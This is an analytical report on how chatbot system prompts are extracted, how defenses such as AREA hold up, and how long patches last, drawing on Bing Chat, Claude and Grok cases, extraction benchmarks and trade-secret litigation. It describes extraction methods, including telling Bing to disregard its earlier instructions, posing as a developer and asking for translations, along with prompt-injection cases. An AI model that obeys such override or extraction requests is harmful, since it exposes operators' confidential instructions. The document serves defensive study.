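AREA, the method that Yang and colleagues designed after their study of attention drift, leaves the system prompt in place. It adds a defensive instruction with a fixed refusal sentence, followed by a soft prompt of eight vectors. The optimization changes only these vectors, and it minimizes a weighted sum:

L = λ_t L_t + λ_b L_b + λ_u L_u

The first term, L_t, falls as the first token of the reply attends more to the defensive instruction relative to the user's message. L_b falls as the refusal sentence becomes more likely after an attack query. L_u measures how far the model's answers to ordinary questions differ from those it would give without the defense. The weights λ_t, λ_b and λ_u balance the three aims.

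AREA leaked slightly more than SysVec and PromptObfuscation but remained much more useful. Its usefulness scores were 0.4 to 0.8 points below those of a defensive instruction alone, while SysVec's were 2.5 to 3.3 points below. Preparing AREA took about nine minutes per system prompt on one high-end graphics processor, compared with 12 to 39 minutes for the other two methods. The researchers' combined score weights secrecy and usefulness equally and puts AREA first, but an operator mainly concerned with secrecy could reasonably prefer SysVec.

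Removing AREA's attention term weakened protection on Llama-3.1, which is limited evidence for the theory that attention to the instruction matters. Removing the term that rewards the refusal sentence weakened protection somewhat more, so much of AREA's benefit may come from ordinary training to refuse.

Yang and colleagues tested AREA against several adaptive attacks on Llama-3.1. In one test, GPT-5.4 wrote queries designed to exploit the method, for example by imitating the defensive instruction or asking for encoded output. Leakage scores stayed between 1.00 and 1.34, compared with 6.09 to 7.54 for an undefended model. In another test, the attacker used the model's internals to optimize a 20-token string against a substitute system prompt. This raised the leakage score only to 2.39 with AREA, compared with 8.02 for the undefended model.

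The most revealing test used up to 500 queries against each system prompt, and a language model rewrote the most promising ones after every round. When the attacker could judge success only from the replies, AREA's leakage rose slightly but stayed low. The researchers then compared the same attempts with the real prompt to find the best extraction. Its embedding similarity to the prompt reached about 0.67 after 90 rounds, mostly through paraphrases and general descriptions.

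No real attacker has the original prompt to compare against, so the researchers treat this result as an upper bound. An attacker might still come close to it by checking where many replies agree, as Zhang and colleagues did, although agreement is harder to judge between paraphrases. Yang and colleagues recovered some of the lost protection by lowering λ_u, the weight on ordinary usefulness, from 1 to between 0.4 and 0.6.

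## How soon extraction works again after a patch

An operator who patches a live chatbot needs to know how many days the patch will last. There is much less evidence about this than about how many attempts a fixed defense withstands, which is what laboratory tests measure. Many reports that seem to show how long a patch lasted measure something else.

### Three measures of speed

The time from release to first leak runs from a product's launch to the first published extraction. The time to next extraction runs from a patch to the next successful extraction from the patched product. The rate of new techniques is the number of new kinds of attack published per year.

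The time to next extraction is the time between a patch and the next leak. A headline such as "leaked within hours of launch" gives only the time from release to first leak. If the operator never tried to keep the prompt secret, there was no patch, so there is no time to next extraction to measure. The short time to first leak then mostly reflects how eager people were to look.

The rate of new techniques doesn't depend on these dates. Since 2022, people have published about eight kinds, or about two a year, ranging from direct requests to agents that choose among techniques. Another reader could group them differently. A patch can outlast several new techniques if none of them works on that product, or fail the same day to a technique that is years old.

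### Bing Chat in February 2023

The clearest public case of a patch followed by a second extraction, and one of the oldest, is Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Microsoft announced the new Bing, with the chatbot built in, on 7 February 2023 and gave access to a limited group of testers. According to Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023), a Stanford student named Kevin Liu extracted the system prompt the next day. He told the chatbot to disregard its earlier instructions and asked what was at the beginning of the text above. The reply listed rules for an assistant codenamed Sydney, including a rule against revealing the codename.

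On 9 February, another student, Marvin von Hagen, also obtained the rules by posing as an OpenAI developer. *Microsoft's Bing chatbot AI is susceptible to several types of "prompt injection"* (Jeffrey, 2023) reports that the two versions matched word for word. A Microsoft spokesperson confirmed on 14 February that Liu's text was genuine.

By Friday 10 February, Liu's original query had stopped working. He told Ars Technica he would be surprised if Microsoft had done more than slightly adjust a content filter, and he suspected there were ways around it. He then found one by claiming that the chatbot was in a special mode for developers, mentioning facts he already knew about Sydney as apparent proof, and asking it to recite its first five rules as a self-test.

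If Microsoft patched the chatbot, it did so between Liu's success on 8 February and his failure on 10 February. His second success came after that failure and before Ars Technica updated its article on 14 February, which puts it between a few hours and six days after any patch.

It is unclear whether Microsoft patched Bing to stop both students' tricks. Jeffrey writes that it did, but in the comment that Ars Technica quotes, Microsoft doesn't mention a fix and calls the rules "part of an evolving list of controls". Chatbots also answer partly at random, so a few failures don't prove that anything has changed. If a query works half the time, three tries in a row will all fail one time in eight.

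Jeffrey illustrates Liu's second method with a post dated 9 February, the day before the first query reportedly stopped working. The post may come from an earlier test, but if it does show the second method, Liu already had another working query when Microsoft blocked the first. Either way, he didn't need a new kind of attack, because he again posed as a developer, as von Hagen had done.

Zhang and colleagues extracted the prompt again by asking for it in Japanese. They took the idea of translation partly from successes that Matt Rickard had listed online in May 2023, so their extraction probably came at least three months after Liu's. They suspected that a filter was blocking English copies by then. Liu's second method had still produced the rules in English, so if they were right, Microsoft may have added the filter after February. Nobody outside the company can calculate how long the filter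 held without knowing when it was added.

### Claude Opus 5 on its release day

Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) date the launch of Claude Opus 5 to 24 July 2026. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5*, reported the launch at 1 p.m. Eastern time. The same day, someone posted online what they said was the model's system prompt, so the first leak came within hours of the release.

Anthropic's own version carries the same date. An excerpt of the posted text matches Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), the French edition of the company's documentation, word for word except in a few paragraphs. The match is limited evidence of extraction, because someone could have copied those passages from Anthropic's website. The posted text is far longer than the official one, and the extra material would be more informative, but readers have no official text to check it against.

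The extra length is plausible. Willison notes that Anthropic's published prompts omit the descriptions of the tools the chatbot can use. When Claude Opus 4.7 came out in April 2026, he simply asked it for an exact copy of those descriptions and received a list. According to a reply Willison got from Claude on another occasion, its rules for ending a conversation came from one of several blocks that follow the core prompt when certain features are on. A chatbot's explanation of its own input is weak evidence, but this one fits the difference in length.

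Anthropic later revised the official prompt. The version dated 9 November in the Indonesian edition, *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), adds guidance on children's medicine and on writing plainly, and changes the spelling "judgement" to "judgment". So, as with Claude 3, an extraction from July has to be compared with the July text.

A similar leak followed the release of Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. The security vendor Penligent reports that Pliny, who runs a collection of leaked prompts called CL4R1T4S, posted a text of more than 270,000 characters shortly after launch. Penligent accepts that the file exists but considers its contents an open question.

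Leaks this close to launch are weak evidence of how long a patch lasts, because people who collect prompts know roughly when to look and can have queries ready that worked on the previous model.

### Other dated cases

Two cases from 2025 show how easily an outsider can mistake some other change for a patch. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt because an update had made GPT-4o flatter its users. By early on 29 April, Willison had published a comparison of the old and new prompts, both of which Pliny had extracted. OpenAI confirmed the change, but its purpose was to reduce flattery, so the interval doesn't measure how long a patch against extraction lasted.

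In July, an anonymous user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, xAI's most expensive chatbot at the time, refused to show its prompt and sometimes stopped partway through printing it. This looked like a new defense, but Willison later added that the chat window may instead have failed to display the prompt's formatting tags, or that the text may have come from a web search that found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt.

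The table lists these cases and others that can be dated at least approximately. "None known" means there is no sign of a patch against extraction before the event.

| Date | Product | What happened | Interval | Patch against extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 February 2023 | Bing Chat | Liu extracted the prompt | One day after the announcement | None known |
| 10–14 February 2023 | Bing Chat | Liu extracted it by another method | Up to six days after a patch | Inferred from a failed query |
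| Probably after May 2023 | Bing Chat | Zhang and colleagues extracted it in Japanese | Unknown | Inferred from a failed English query |
| 13 March 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Zhang and colleagues extracted a prompt with this date | Nine days after the date on a public copy | None known, though Anthropic had probably revised the prompt |
| By December 2024 | Website chatbot plugin studied by Kaya and colleagues | The developer moved conversation records to its server | Next extraction unknown | Change confirmed |
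| 29 April 2025 | ChatGPT with GPT-4o | Willison compared prompts from before and after a change | About two days after the change | None known, since the confirmed change concerned flattery |
| 12 July 2025 | Grok 4 Heavy | A user reported that it withheld its prompt | Unknown | Inferred, then disputed |
| 29 July 2025 | ChatGPT study mode | Willison obtained the prompt by asking | Same day as launch | None known |
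| 15 August 2025 | GPT-5 through the API | Tommy Hughes reported a hidden prompt | About a week after launch | None known, though the model resisted requests |
| January 2026 | Claude Code | Zheng and colleagues obtained the prompt by asking | Unknown | None known |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Willison obtained tool descriptions by asking | Within days of launch | None known |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Someone posted a long prompt | Same day as launch | None known |
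| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Pliny posted a long prompt | Shortly after launch | None known |

Only Liu's second extraction gives a usable time between a patch and the next extraction, and that patch is inferred. A confirmed change to the website plugin blocked forged messages, but it is unknown whether typed requests could still extract prompts afterward. Most of the other intervals measure how quickly people examined a new product or a new prompt.

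### Revision rates and repository dates

Operators revise system prompts for many reasons, and outsiders can mistake a revision for a patch. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) measured revisions in a corpus of 407 prompts from 62 vendors, gathered from four public collections between 17 June and 11 July 2026. Anthropic had published 31 of the prompts, and the other 376 were leaks or reconstructions.

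Anthropic's prompts give the most reliable rates because the company dated them itself. They span 685 days, from 12 July 2024 to 28 May 2026. The researchers found 12 releases for the Sonnet models and 9 for the Opus models in that period. The average gap between releases was at most about 62 days for Sonnet and 86 days for Opus.

The system prompt changed by an average of 1,319 words between consecutive Sonnet releases, with about 840 added and 480 removed, for a net gain of 362. For Opus, the averages were 1,424 words changed and a net gain of 585. Someone who wants an accurate copy has to extract the prompt again every couple of months, whether or not the operator tries to block extraction.

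The leaked prompts seem to change much faster than the official ones. In one chain of leaked Claude prompts, consecutive copies differed by an average of 15,049 added and removed words, more than ten times the official figure. The averages were 9,632 for ChatGPT and 1,940 for Grok. Patsakis and colleagues treat the high figures as evidence that the record of leaks is unstable, and warn against reading them as a history of the product. For example, one leaked copy may include tool descriptions that the next one omits.

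Some of the extra change may still be real. Anthropic's published prompts leave out most of the text about tools, so the official chain can't show how often that text changes. In the largest leaked step, from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, 10,262 of the 16,946 added words concerned tools and procedures.

Repository dates are even less useful for measuring how long patches last. At best, the date on an entry shows that somebody had the text by that day. That person may have extracted it weeks earlier, after many failures, and the operator may have patched the product in the meantime.

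The date may not even be the day someone added the file. Git, the software behind these repositories, lets contributors choose the date that appears on a change. In *Claude system prompts as a git timeline*, Willison (2026) used what he calls "fake git commit dates" to arrange Anthropic's prompts by release. This helps with browsing, but treating such dates as leak dates would give wrong answers.

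0DIN's *System Prompts*, a commercial catalog of leaks, records each text's capture date. This comes closer to what a researcher needs, but only customers on paid plans can see the catalog. Researchers also can't tell from a capture date when an operator patched the chatbot or how many people failed to get past the patch.

### Do attackers need new techniques?

A patch should last longer if attackers need a new method to break it. In the JustAsk tests, 33 of 41 models revealed their system prompts after a single request that asked them to reflect on their guidelines. The other eight, mainly from OpenAI's GPT family, required a sequence of messages.

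These results overstate how well simple requests work. Zheng and colleagues rated 28 of the 41 extractions as weak, meaning that the model gave only a generic description, which may not have come from a hidden prompt. At least 20 of the 33 extractions that took one request were therefore weak.

ChatGPT's study mode, Claude Code and Claude Opus 4.7 all produced instructions or tool descriptions when someone asked plainly. But Willison observed in 2025 that OpenAI mostly no longer seemed to try to keep its prompts secret. These examples show that old methods work when the operator offers little resistance, but not that they can defeat a patch.

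Zheng and colleagues also compared older techniques with JustAsk on five production assistants, four tools for programmers and one search assistant, Perplexity Sonar. The scores measure how similar in meaning the extracted text is to the reference prompt. JustAsk had up to 15 attempts.

| Assistant | Raccoon templates from 2024 | Optimized queries (PLeak) | Inference from replies | JustAsk | JustAsk with Raccoon templates |
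|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 0.919 | 0.856 | 0.573 | 0.872 | 0.919 |
| Codex CLI | 0.589 | 0.372 | 0.310 | 0.671 | 0.671 |
| Cursor Agent CLI | 0.618 | 0.440 | 0.347 | 0.621 | 0.636 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 0.450 | 0.429 | 0.423 | 0.680 | 0.727 |
| Copilot CLI | 0.455 | 0.416 | 0.445 | 0.669 | 0.669 |
| Average | 0.606 | 0.503 | 0.420 | 0.703 | 0.724 |

Raccoon's handwritten templates did better than JustAsk on Gemini CLI, which Google launched in June 2025, after the templates came out. The old technique clearly worked, but Gemini CLI was an easy target because Google publishes its source code, including the prompt, and so had little reason to protect the text.

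The templates did much worse on the three closed products, Cursor, Perplexity and Copilot. JustAsk scored higher on them, from 0.621 to 0.680, but these scores were still too low to show that it had recovered any product's instructions.

Adding the old templates to JustAsk raised its score on three assistants and lowered it on none. The gain on Perplexity is odd, because the templates alone scored only 0.450 there. The templates may work better when combined with JustAsk's other techniques, or the gain may be due to chance.

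Zheng and colleagues present the templates' laboratory scores, 0.950 on DeepSeek V3 and 0.701 on GPT-4o, as a fall in performance as targets become harder. That is reasonable as a comparison between models, but it doesn't show that the templates have become less effective over time. GPT-4o, on which they did worse, is the older model. OpenAI first released it in May 2024, seven months before DeepSeek released V3. To measure a decline over time, researchers would have to test the templates on successive versions of one product.

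The web presentation *Case Study* reports consistent extractions from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 by getting the model to expand on a summary of its instructions. The approach survived several months of updates if each model was tested soon after its release, but if all three were tested around the same time, the results show only that it worked on several models.

In an earlier contest at SaTML 2024, a conference on secure machine learning, teams built defenses for a secret string in a system prompt and then tried to extract one another's secrets. The organizers, Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, reported that attackers got past every defense at least once, and they published more than 137,000 attack conversations. However, the target was a short secret rather than a whole prompt. The teams also built their defenses before the attack phase instead of patching them after each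 leak, so the contest doesn't show how soon extraction works again after a patch.

### How to estimate a rate

With enough dated patches, it would be fairly simple to estimate how quickly they fail, but the calculation has to include patches that nobody has broken yet. Suppose an operator patches six chatbots. Extraction works again on four of them after 2, 5, 9 and 30 days. The other two patches are still holding when the operator stops observing them, after 60 and 94 days.

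The estimated rate is the number of extractions divided by the total number of patched days:

λ = d / Σ t_i

Here d is the number of patches that failed, and t_i is the number of days patch i held or, if it never failed, the number of days it was observed. With d equal to 4 and the t_i adding up to 200 days, λ is 4/200, or 0.02 extractions per day. If the rate is constant, the average time to the next extraction is 1/λ, or 50 days.

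An operator who counted only the broken patches would get an average of (2 + 5 + 9 + 30)/4, or 11.5 days. That is less than a quarter of the average that includes the two unbroken patches, which contribute most of the patched time. Four extractions are still too few to estimate that longer average precisely, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 20 to 180 days.

The assumption of a constant rate may also be wrong. In the first 10 days after a patch, the six chatbots have three extractions in 46 patched days, or 0.065 per day. After that, they have one in 154 days, or 0.0065 per day, a tenth of the earlier rate. Real patches could show the same pattern if attackers quickly broke the weak ones and only the strong ones remained. An operator would then learn more from separate rates for new and older patches than from one average.

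Bing Chat is only one observation. Even if its patch held for the full six days, a single extraction would be compatible with a true average anywhere from less than two days to nearly eight months. That range also assumes that the extraction rate is constant and that Bing Chat was a typical product, but it was unusually famous.

A patch tends to fail sooner on a popular chatbot because the chatbot receives more extraction attempts. If people make *a* attempts per day and each works with a small probability *s*, approximately *a* × *s* attempts succeed per day. Suppose two chatbots have the same patch, and one attempt in 1,000 gets past it on either. The patch would last about two days on average on the one that receives 500 attempts a day, and about 19 years on the one that receives a single attempt a week.

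### What distorts the public record

People post about successful extractions but have nothing to post when a patch holds, so news reports will contain many short intervals and few unbroken patches. In the invented example, this bias alone would reduce the estimate from 50 days to 11.5. Some attackers also keep their successes private, which pushes the estimate up because a patch may appear to hold long after someone has broken it. Public reports offer no good way to tell which error is larger.

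Operators rarely announce when they patch a chatbot, so outsiders usually notice only when an old query fails. Suppose an operator patches a chatbot on 1 June, a user notices on 11 June, and the user gets around the patch on 12 June. The user would report that the patch lasted one day, although it lasted 11. If nobody retries the old query, the patch may never be recorded.

No controlled study appears to have measured how soon prompts are extracted again from live products after a patch. Yang and colleagues tested many applications, but they didn't patch them and follow what happened. Deep and colleagues came closer by recording how many rounds of automated attack each defense lasted in the laboratory, but those rounds can't be converted into days without knowing how often real users try to extract prompts.

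An operator could measure how long patches hold in its own products. It knows the date of every patch and the exact system prompt in use each day, and it could send a fixed number of old and new attack queries daily. It would have to follow each patch until extraction worked again or the study ended, and include the patches that were still holding at the end in its results. Testing some unpatched copies at the same time would show whether extraction failed because of the patch or because of an unrelated change to the model.

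## What one more patch is worth

A patch's value is roughly the number of extra days it keeps the prompt secret, multiplied by what a day of secrecy is worth to the operator, minus the cost of the work and any loss in the chatbot's usefulness. The same patch can add five weeks of secrecy to one product and a single day to another, depending on how quickly each product's prompt was leaking before.

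### Days of secrecy

Suppose leaks arrive at a constant rate of λ per day and the operator replaces the prompt after T days. The chance that the prompt is still secret on day t is e^(−λt). Adding up these chances over the life of the version gives the average number of days it stays secret:

S = ∫₀ᵀ e^(−λt) dt = (1 − e^(−λT)) / λ

If the operator never changed the prompt, the mean time to a leak would be 1/λ. The table uses T = 60 days, which is realistic for a product that changes often, since Anthropic's Sonnet releases averaged at most about 62 days apart.

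| Mean time to a leak | Average secret days out of 60 | Chance of no leak in 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.0 | Almost none |
| 2 days | 2.0 | Almost none |
| 10 days | 10.0 | 0.2% |
| 30 days | 25.9 | 14% |
| 60 days | 37.9 | 37% |
| 600 days | 57.1 | 90% |

A patch that raises the mean time to extraction from 1 day to 2 makes the chatbot twice as hard to extract from, but keeps the prompt secret for only about one more day. Raising the mean from 1 day to 60 adds about 37 days. The gain is also small when the mean is already long, because a prompt can't stay secret for longer than it is in use. A tenfold improvement adds 9 days if the mean starts at 1 day, about 35 if it starts at 12, and fewer than 3 if it starts at 600. Patches are therefore worth least on famous chatbots that people attack all day and on obscure ones that hardly anyone attacks.

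These figures assume that the patch is in place when the version goes live. But operators usually patch after a leak, and a published prompt can't be made secret again, so the patch can protect only later versions. Attackers may break it before the next version is released.

Suppose a prompt leaks on day 1, the operator installs a patch on day 3, and a new version of the prompt is due on day 60. If the patch's mean time to next extraction is 60 days, it has a 39% chance (e^(−57/60)) of surviving until the new version is released. In that case, the new prompt stays secret for 37.9 days on average. If someone breaks the patch sooner, attackers can use the same query on the new prompt, which might then last only a day, as the old one did. Across both cases, the new prompt stays secret for about 15 days on average (0.39 × 37.9 + 0.61 × 1), 14 more than without the patch. The operator would do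 better to hold the patch back and release it with the new prompt, which would gain 37 days. The 14-day estimate may be too low, though, because people have less reason to attack a chatbot whose prompt they can already read.

### Testing the assumptions

A constant leak rate is the easiest assumption to doubt, because people who collect prompts are most active just after a release. In the previous section's invented data, the rate was 0.065 per day for the first 10 days after a patch and 0.0065 per day after that. At those rates, a version deployed for 60 days stays secret for about 30 days on average. Using the average rate of 0.02 per day throughout gives 35 days, so assuming a constant rate overstates the patch's benefit somewhat but doesn't change the overall conclusion.

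A bigger error is that the formula treats every version as a new secret. Anthropic revises its prompts from one release to the next, so anyone with the old text already knows the parts that stayed the same. If only a quarter of a version's text is new, 37 extra days of secrecy protect only that quarter.

Some operators replace prompts much faster than every 60 days. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) shows edits to the prompt of xAI's "Ask Grok" feature on 9, 12 and 15 July 2025. With a T of 3 days and a mean time to a leak of 10 days, each version would stay secret for 2.6 of its 3 days, or 86% of its life. The protection would be weaker than this figure suggests, because each of the edits shown changed only a few lines, so a leaked copy of one version would have given away most of the next.

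Finally, λ has to include extractions that attackers keep private, since a competitor can copy a prompt that never appears online.

### Attempts and deterrence

A patch can also protect a prompt by making people give up. If each attempt works with probability s, the number of attempts needed for an even chance of success is

k = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − s)

If attempts are independent and each succeeds 30% of the time, an attacker needs two attempts for at least an even chance of extracting the prompt (k = 1.9). At a 3% success rate, k rises to 23, and at 0.3% it is 231.

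A curious user may not be willing to make 23 attempts. A user who gives up after three succeeds 66% of the time when s is 30%, but only 9% of the time when s is 3%. A patch that lowers s from 30% to 3% therefore gives an operator a lot of protection against casual copying.

The protection weakens as more people try, because only one has to succeed and post the prompt. If five users try three times each, the patch lowers the chance that at least one of them succeeds from more than 99% to 37%. With 100 such users, the chance is still above 99.9% after the patch.

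Automation removes most of what still deters attackers. Zhang and colleagues paid less than a dollar for 105 queries to GPT-4. At that price, 23 attempts cost about 20 cents and 231 cost about two dollars. A script that sends 500 messages overnight has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once, even if each message has only a 0.3% chance.

A determined user can also change s for everyone else. The formula treats attempts as independent, with the same odds each time, but an attacker who finds a wording that works half the time can publish it. The next person then needs one attempt instead of 23, and the patch's benefit is lost, whatever average success rate the operator measured in testing.

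Operators can also make repeated attempts harder. If a service suspends an account after 20 suspicious messages, an attacker whose success rate per message, s, is 3% has a 46% chance of succeeding before the suspension. A free account is easy to replace, but one that requires a professional license is harder, and using someone else's license also exposes the attacker to legal claims.

### Do the flaws run out?

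A patch would be worth more if it brought the chatbot closer to having no flaws left. Suppose that ten attack queries work on a chatbot, that people are equally likely to discover each one, and that the first discovery takes a day on average. Blocking that query raises the mean time to the next discovery to 1.1 days. Blocking five raises it to 2 days, and blocking nine raises it to 10, so each patch adds more time than the one before. But if 1,000 queries work and the first discovery still takes a day on average, nine patches raise the mean to only 1.01 days.

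Researchers have long argued about which of these cases better describes ordinary software. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) explain how to tell in *Software Security Economics*. If flaws are running out, fixes should become rarer.

In 2004, Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, looked for that decline in a public database of security flaws. He compared two models. In one, people find flaws at a constant rate, as if the supply were endless. In the other, the rate is proportional to the number still undiscovered:

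rate(t) = N b e^(−bt)

Here N is the total number of flaws and b is a constant that sets how fast people find them. Rescorla applied both ideas to Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, which had between 39 and 111 recorded flaws each. He fitted lines and exponential curves to the data and found no statistically significant downward trend. Another test showed a decline only at the very end of each record, where the data were least complete. He concluded that the data couldn't rule out a constant rate, so they gave no good evidence that years of fixing had made these programs safer.

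Ozment and Schechter thought the database was too imprecise about when each flaw had entered the code, so for *Milk or Wine* (2006) they worked out the dates by hand for OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long made security a priority. Of the 140 flaws people reported over seven and a half years, 87 had been there from the start. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Using a model, Ozment and Schechter estimated that the rate fell from 0.051 reports per day to 0.024, or from one every 20 days to one every 42, and that people had found 67.6% of the original flaws.

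So the flaws seemed to run out, but slowly. Half of the original flaws that people eventually reported took at least 2.6 years to find. Ozment and Schechter had no record of how many people were looking for flaws, so part of the decline could reflect waning interest. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the work to 22 years of OpenBSD and 9 years of the Firefox browser. Both became more secure over time, although newer code wasn't necessarily safer than older code.

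The OpenBSD result, though encouraging for people who patch software, depends on conditions that chatbots mostly lack. At least 61% of the code in the last version studied had not changed since the first, so a flaw fixed early stayed fixed. A chatbot's operator may switch to a new model every few months, long before patching at OpenBSD's pace could exhaust the old model's flaws. Tests on the old model are weak evidence of which queries will work on the new one.

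The flaws also differ. A programmer can usually correct the code that lets an intruder into an operating system. A chatbot reveals its prompt by copying text from its input, which it must be able to do for legitimate requests, and people can ask it to copy text in an enormous number of ways. Some hardening blocks many of these at once. A filter that catches any five consecutive words of the prompt stops every verbatim copy, however the attacker asked for it, but misses translations and ciphers. An operator eliminates more of the possible attacks by blocking a whole class of output than by blocking one query after another.

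Operators of hosted chatbots have one advantage over the software makers in these studies: they can apply a patch for every user at once. Rescorla pointed out that publishing a software flaw also informs attackers, and many machines stay unpatched for months afterward.

### What a leak costs

The days a patch gains are worth little if nobody would do anything harmful with the prompt. Cloning is the most common risk, since every leaking application in Yang and colleagues' study revealed its task logic. A competitor who copies the prompt gets nearly the whole product if the chatbot is just a few paragraphs of instructions on a rented model, but much less if the service is built on private data and a large customer base.

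A delay has some value against cloning. Suppose a patch costs an operator $2,000 in staff time. If it keeps the prompt secret for one more day, it pays for itself only if keeping a competitor away from the prompt is worth $2,000 a day. If it keeps the prompt secret for 37 more days, the break-even point is about $54 a day. Many operators could plausibly justify $54 a day, but few small ones could justify $2,000.

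Credentials appeared in only a small share of the leaked prompts, but they need a different calculation, because someone who obtains an API key can use it at once and a later patch won't stop them. The operator has to cancel the key and issue a new one. The risk therefore depends on the chance that the prompt leaks at all while the key is valid. If the mean time to a leak is 60 days, that chance is 99.8% over a year, even if the operator rewrites the rest of the prompt several times. Reducing it to 10% would take hardening that lasted about nine and a half years on average.

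A leaked prompt can also help with a further attack. Yang and colleagues cite two reports of this. In the first, filed as CVE-2024-5184 in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities, an attacker could send an email assistant crafted text that made it reveal its system prompt and bypass the controls on its actions, which could expose private data. In the second, attackers could use what they learned from the leaked prompt of Windsurf, an AI tool for programmers, to abuse a tool for reading web addresses and steal configuration files, which often contain passwords.

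Neither report shows that keeping the prompt secret would have prevented the damage. In the email assistant, crafted text produced both the leak and the unauthorized actions, so a filter that hid the prompt would not have stopped the actions. In Windsurf, the underlying fault was a tool with too little protection. Attackers could learn about the tool from the prompt, but they could also have found it by asking the assistant what it could do or by watching it work.

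Li and colleagues' laboratory test doesn't settle the question either, because their follow-up attack also worked more often with reconstructions that had almost none of the right keywords. A leak probably saves an attacker some time, but it's hard to say how much it helps beyond that.

### Arguments for not keeping the prompt secret

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software security risks, goes further in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*. It tells operators not to treat the system prompt as a secret or rely on it for security. In one example, the prompt for a bank's chatbot states a $5,000 daily transaction limit. If a customer who reads the prompt can then exceed the limit, the fault is that the system relied on the language model to enforce it.

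OWASP adds that attackers can work out many of a chatbot's rules just by using it and watching what it refuses. This works for rules that come up often, such as a ban on certain topics, but less well for a long set of instructions for an unusual task, which output2prompt and similar methods also recover badly. OWASP's argument is sound for security rules, but a prompt may still have commercial value worth protecting.

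Yang and colleagues cite the same entry, from OWASP's top ten for language model applications, as evidence that leakage is a leading security risk. But OWASP lists leakage because of what operators put in their prompts and what they expect the prompts to enforce, and it states that disclosure of the prompt is not in itself the real danger.

All six platforms that received Yang and colleagues' findings acknowledged the reports. Alibaba and Baidu rated the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities and paid or credited the researchers through their bounty programs. The other four gave no formal rating. As an example of their thinking, Yang and colleagues quote OpenAI's public policy that model safety issues suit bug bounties poorly because they are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

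That policy covers model safety in general, so it isn't a judgment on how serious a leaked prompt is. It is also compatible with the medium ratings, because Alibaba and Baidu judged that the leaks could do real harm, while OpenAI's objection is about whether such problems can be fixed one report at a time. The objection fits the evidence on exhaustion better, and it is a reason not to pay for each new attack query. It is a weaker reason not to pay for finding an API key in a prompt, since an operator can remove a key in minutes.

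Some companies avoid the problem by publishing their prompts. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compared AI companies' practices in July 2025, Anthropic released the Claude 3 prompt as a one-off in March 2024 and has published the prompts for its website and mobile apps since August 2024. It also promised to log changes. xAI began publishing Grok's prompts in May 2025, after an employee's unauthorized edit had led the chatbot to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The institute found no comparable openness at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

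A company loses nothing when someone extracts text it has already published. But Anthropic's and xAI's published prompts have gaps. Anthropic's omit the tool descriptions and don't cover the API, and xAI's lacked a sentence that the company blamed for Grok's antisemitic replies.

xAI's practice may also have changed. An employee once wrote that the company deliberately did not protect its prompts, so that users could see what it asked Grok to do, but that post has since disappeared. In April 2026, Willison described Anthropic as the only major AI company that publishes the prompts of its chat products. He had discussed xAI's collection the year before, so he may have thought it was no longer current, or simply not have had it in mind.

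Publishing a system prompt is easiest for companies whose main asset is the model, since someone who copies Claude's prompt still doesn't have Claude. A small developer with a good prompt on a rented model has more to lose. Most of the 109 people surveyed by Neumann and colleagues wanted to be able to see the system prompts that shape their conversations. The researchers accept that operators can have legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as protecting their methods or worrying that people who know the safety rules will find ways around them.

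### Trade-secret law

Hardening may have legal value even if it doesn't keep a prompt secret for long. The Defend Trade Secrets Act, a US federal law, protects a company's information only if the company takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and others can't readily find it out by proper means. Gershenson and Pope (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, consider how these tests apply to a system prompt that a chatbot can reveal.

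The two lawyers compare a prompt with a program's source code. A company can sell a program and still protect its source code, partly because the code is difficult to reconstruct from the version customers receive. A chatbot, however, may reveal its prompt in answer to a typed question. If the user had legitimate access, a court might decide that the prompt was readily available to anyone who asked.

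A court could rule that attack queries are an improper way to get a system prompt, especially if they break the service's terms of use. Or it could treat them as reverse engineering, which trade-secret law generally allows. According to Gershenson and Pope, stronger defenses make extraction harder and also make the prompt more likely to qualify as a trade secret.

OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical looked likely to test these arguments. In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which runs a chatbot for doctors, sued a competitor, Pathway, in federal court in Massachusetts. It alleged that Pathway had used stolen medical credentials to gain access and then sent attack queries to obtain the system prompt. Bloomberg Law reported in March that lawyers were most interested in the trade-secret claim, and that easy extraction may be a sign that a prompt isn't secret. The law firm Troutman (2025) raised the same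 doubt about a later OpenEvidence suit.

In its motion to dismiss, Pathway Medical (2025) argued that OpenEvidence had not identified a trade secret or described any misappropriation. It also argued that the federal computer fraud law doesn't apply to public websites. According to JD Supra, Pathway's defense also includes the claim that sending queries through a public interface is lawful reverse engineering.

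The court never ruled on any of this in the Pathway case. OpenEvidence withdrew the suit in October 2025, after Doximity, another company it was suing, bought Pathway. OpenEvidence kept the right to sue again and planned to pursue the same allegations in the Doximity case, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). It settled a third suit, against Veracity Health, soon afterward, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025).

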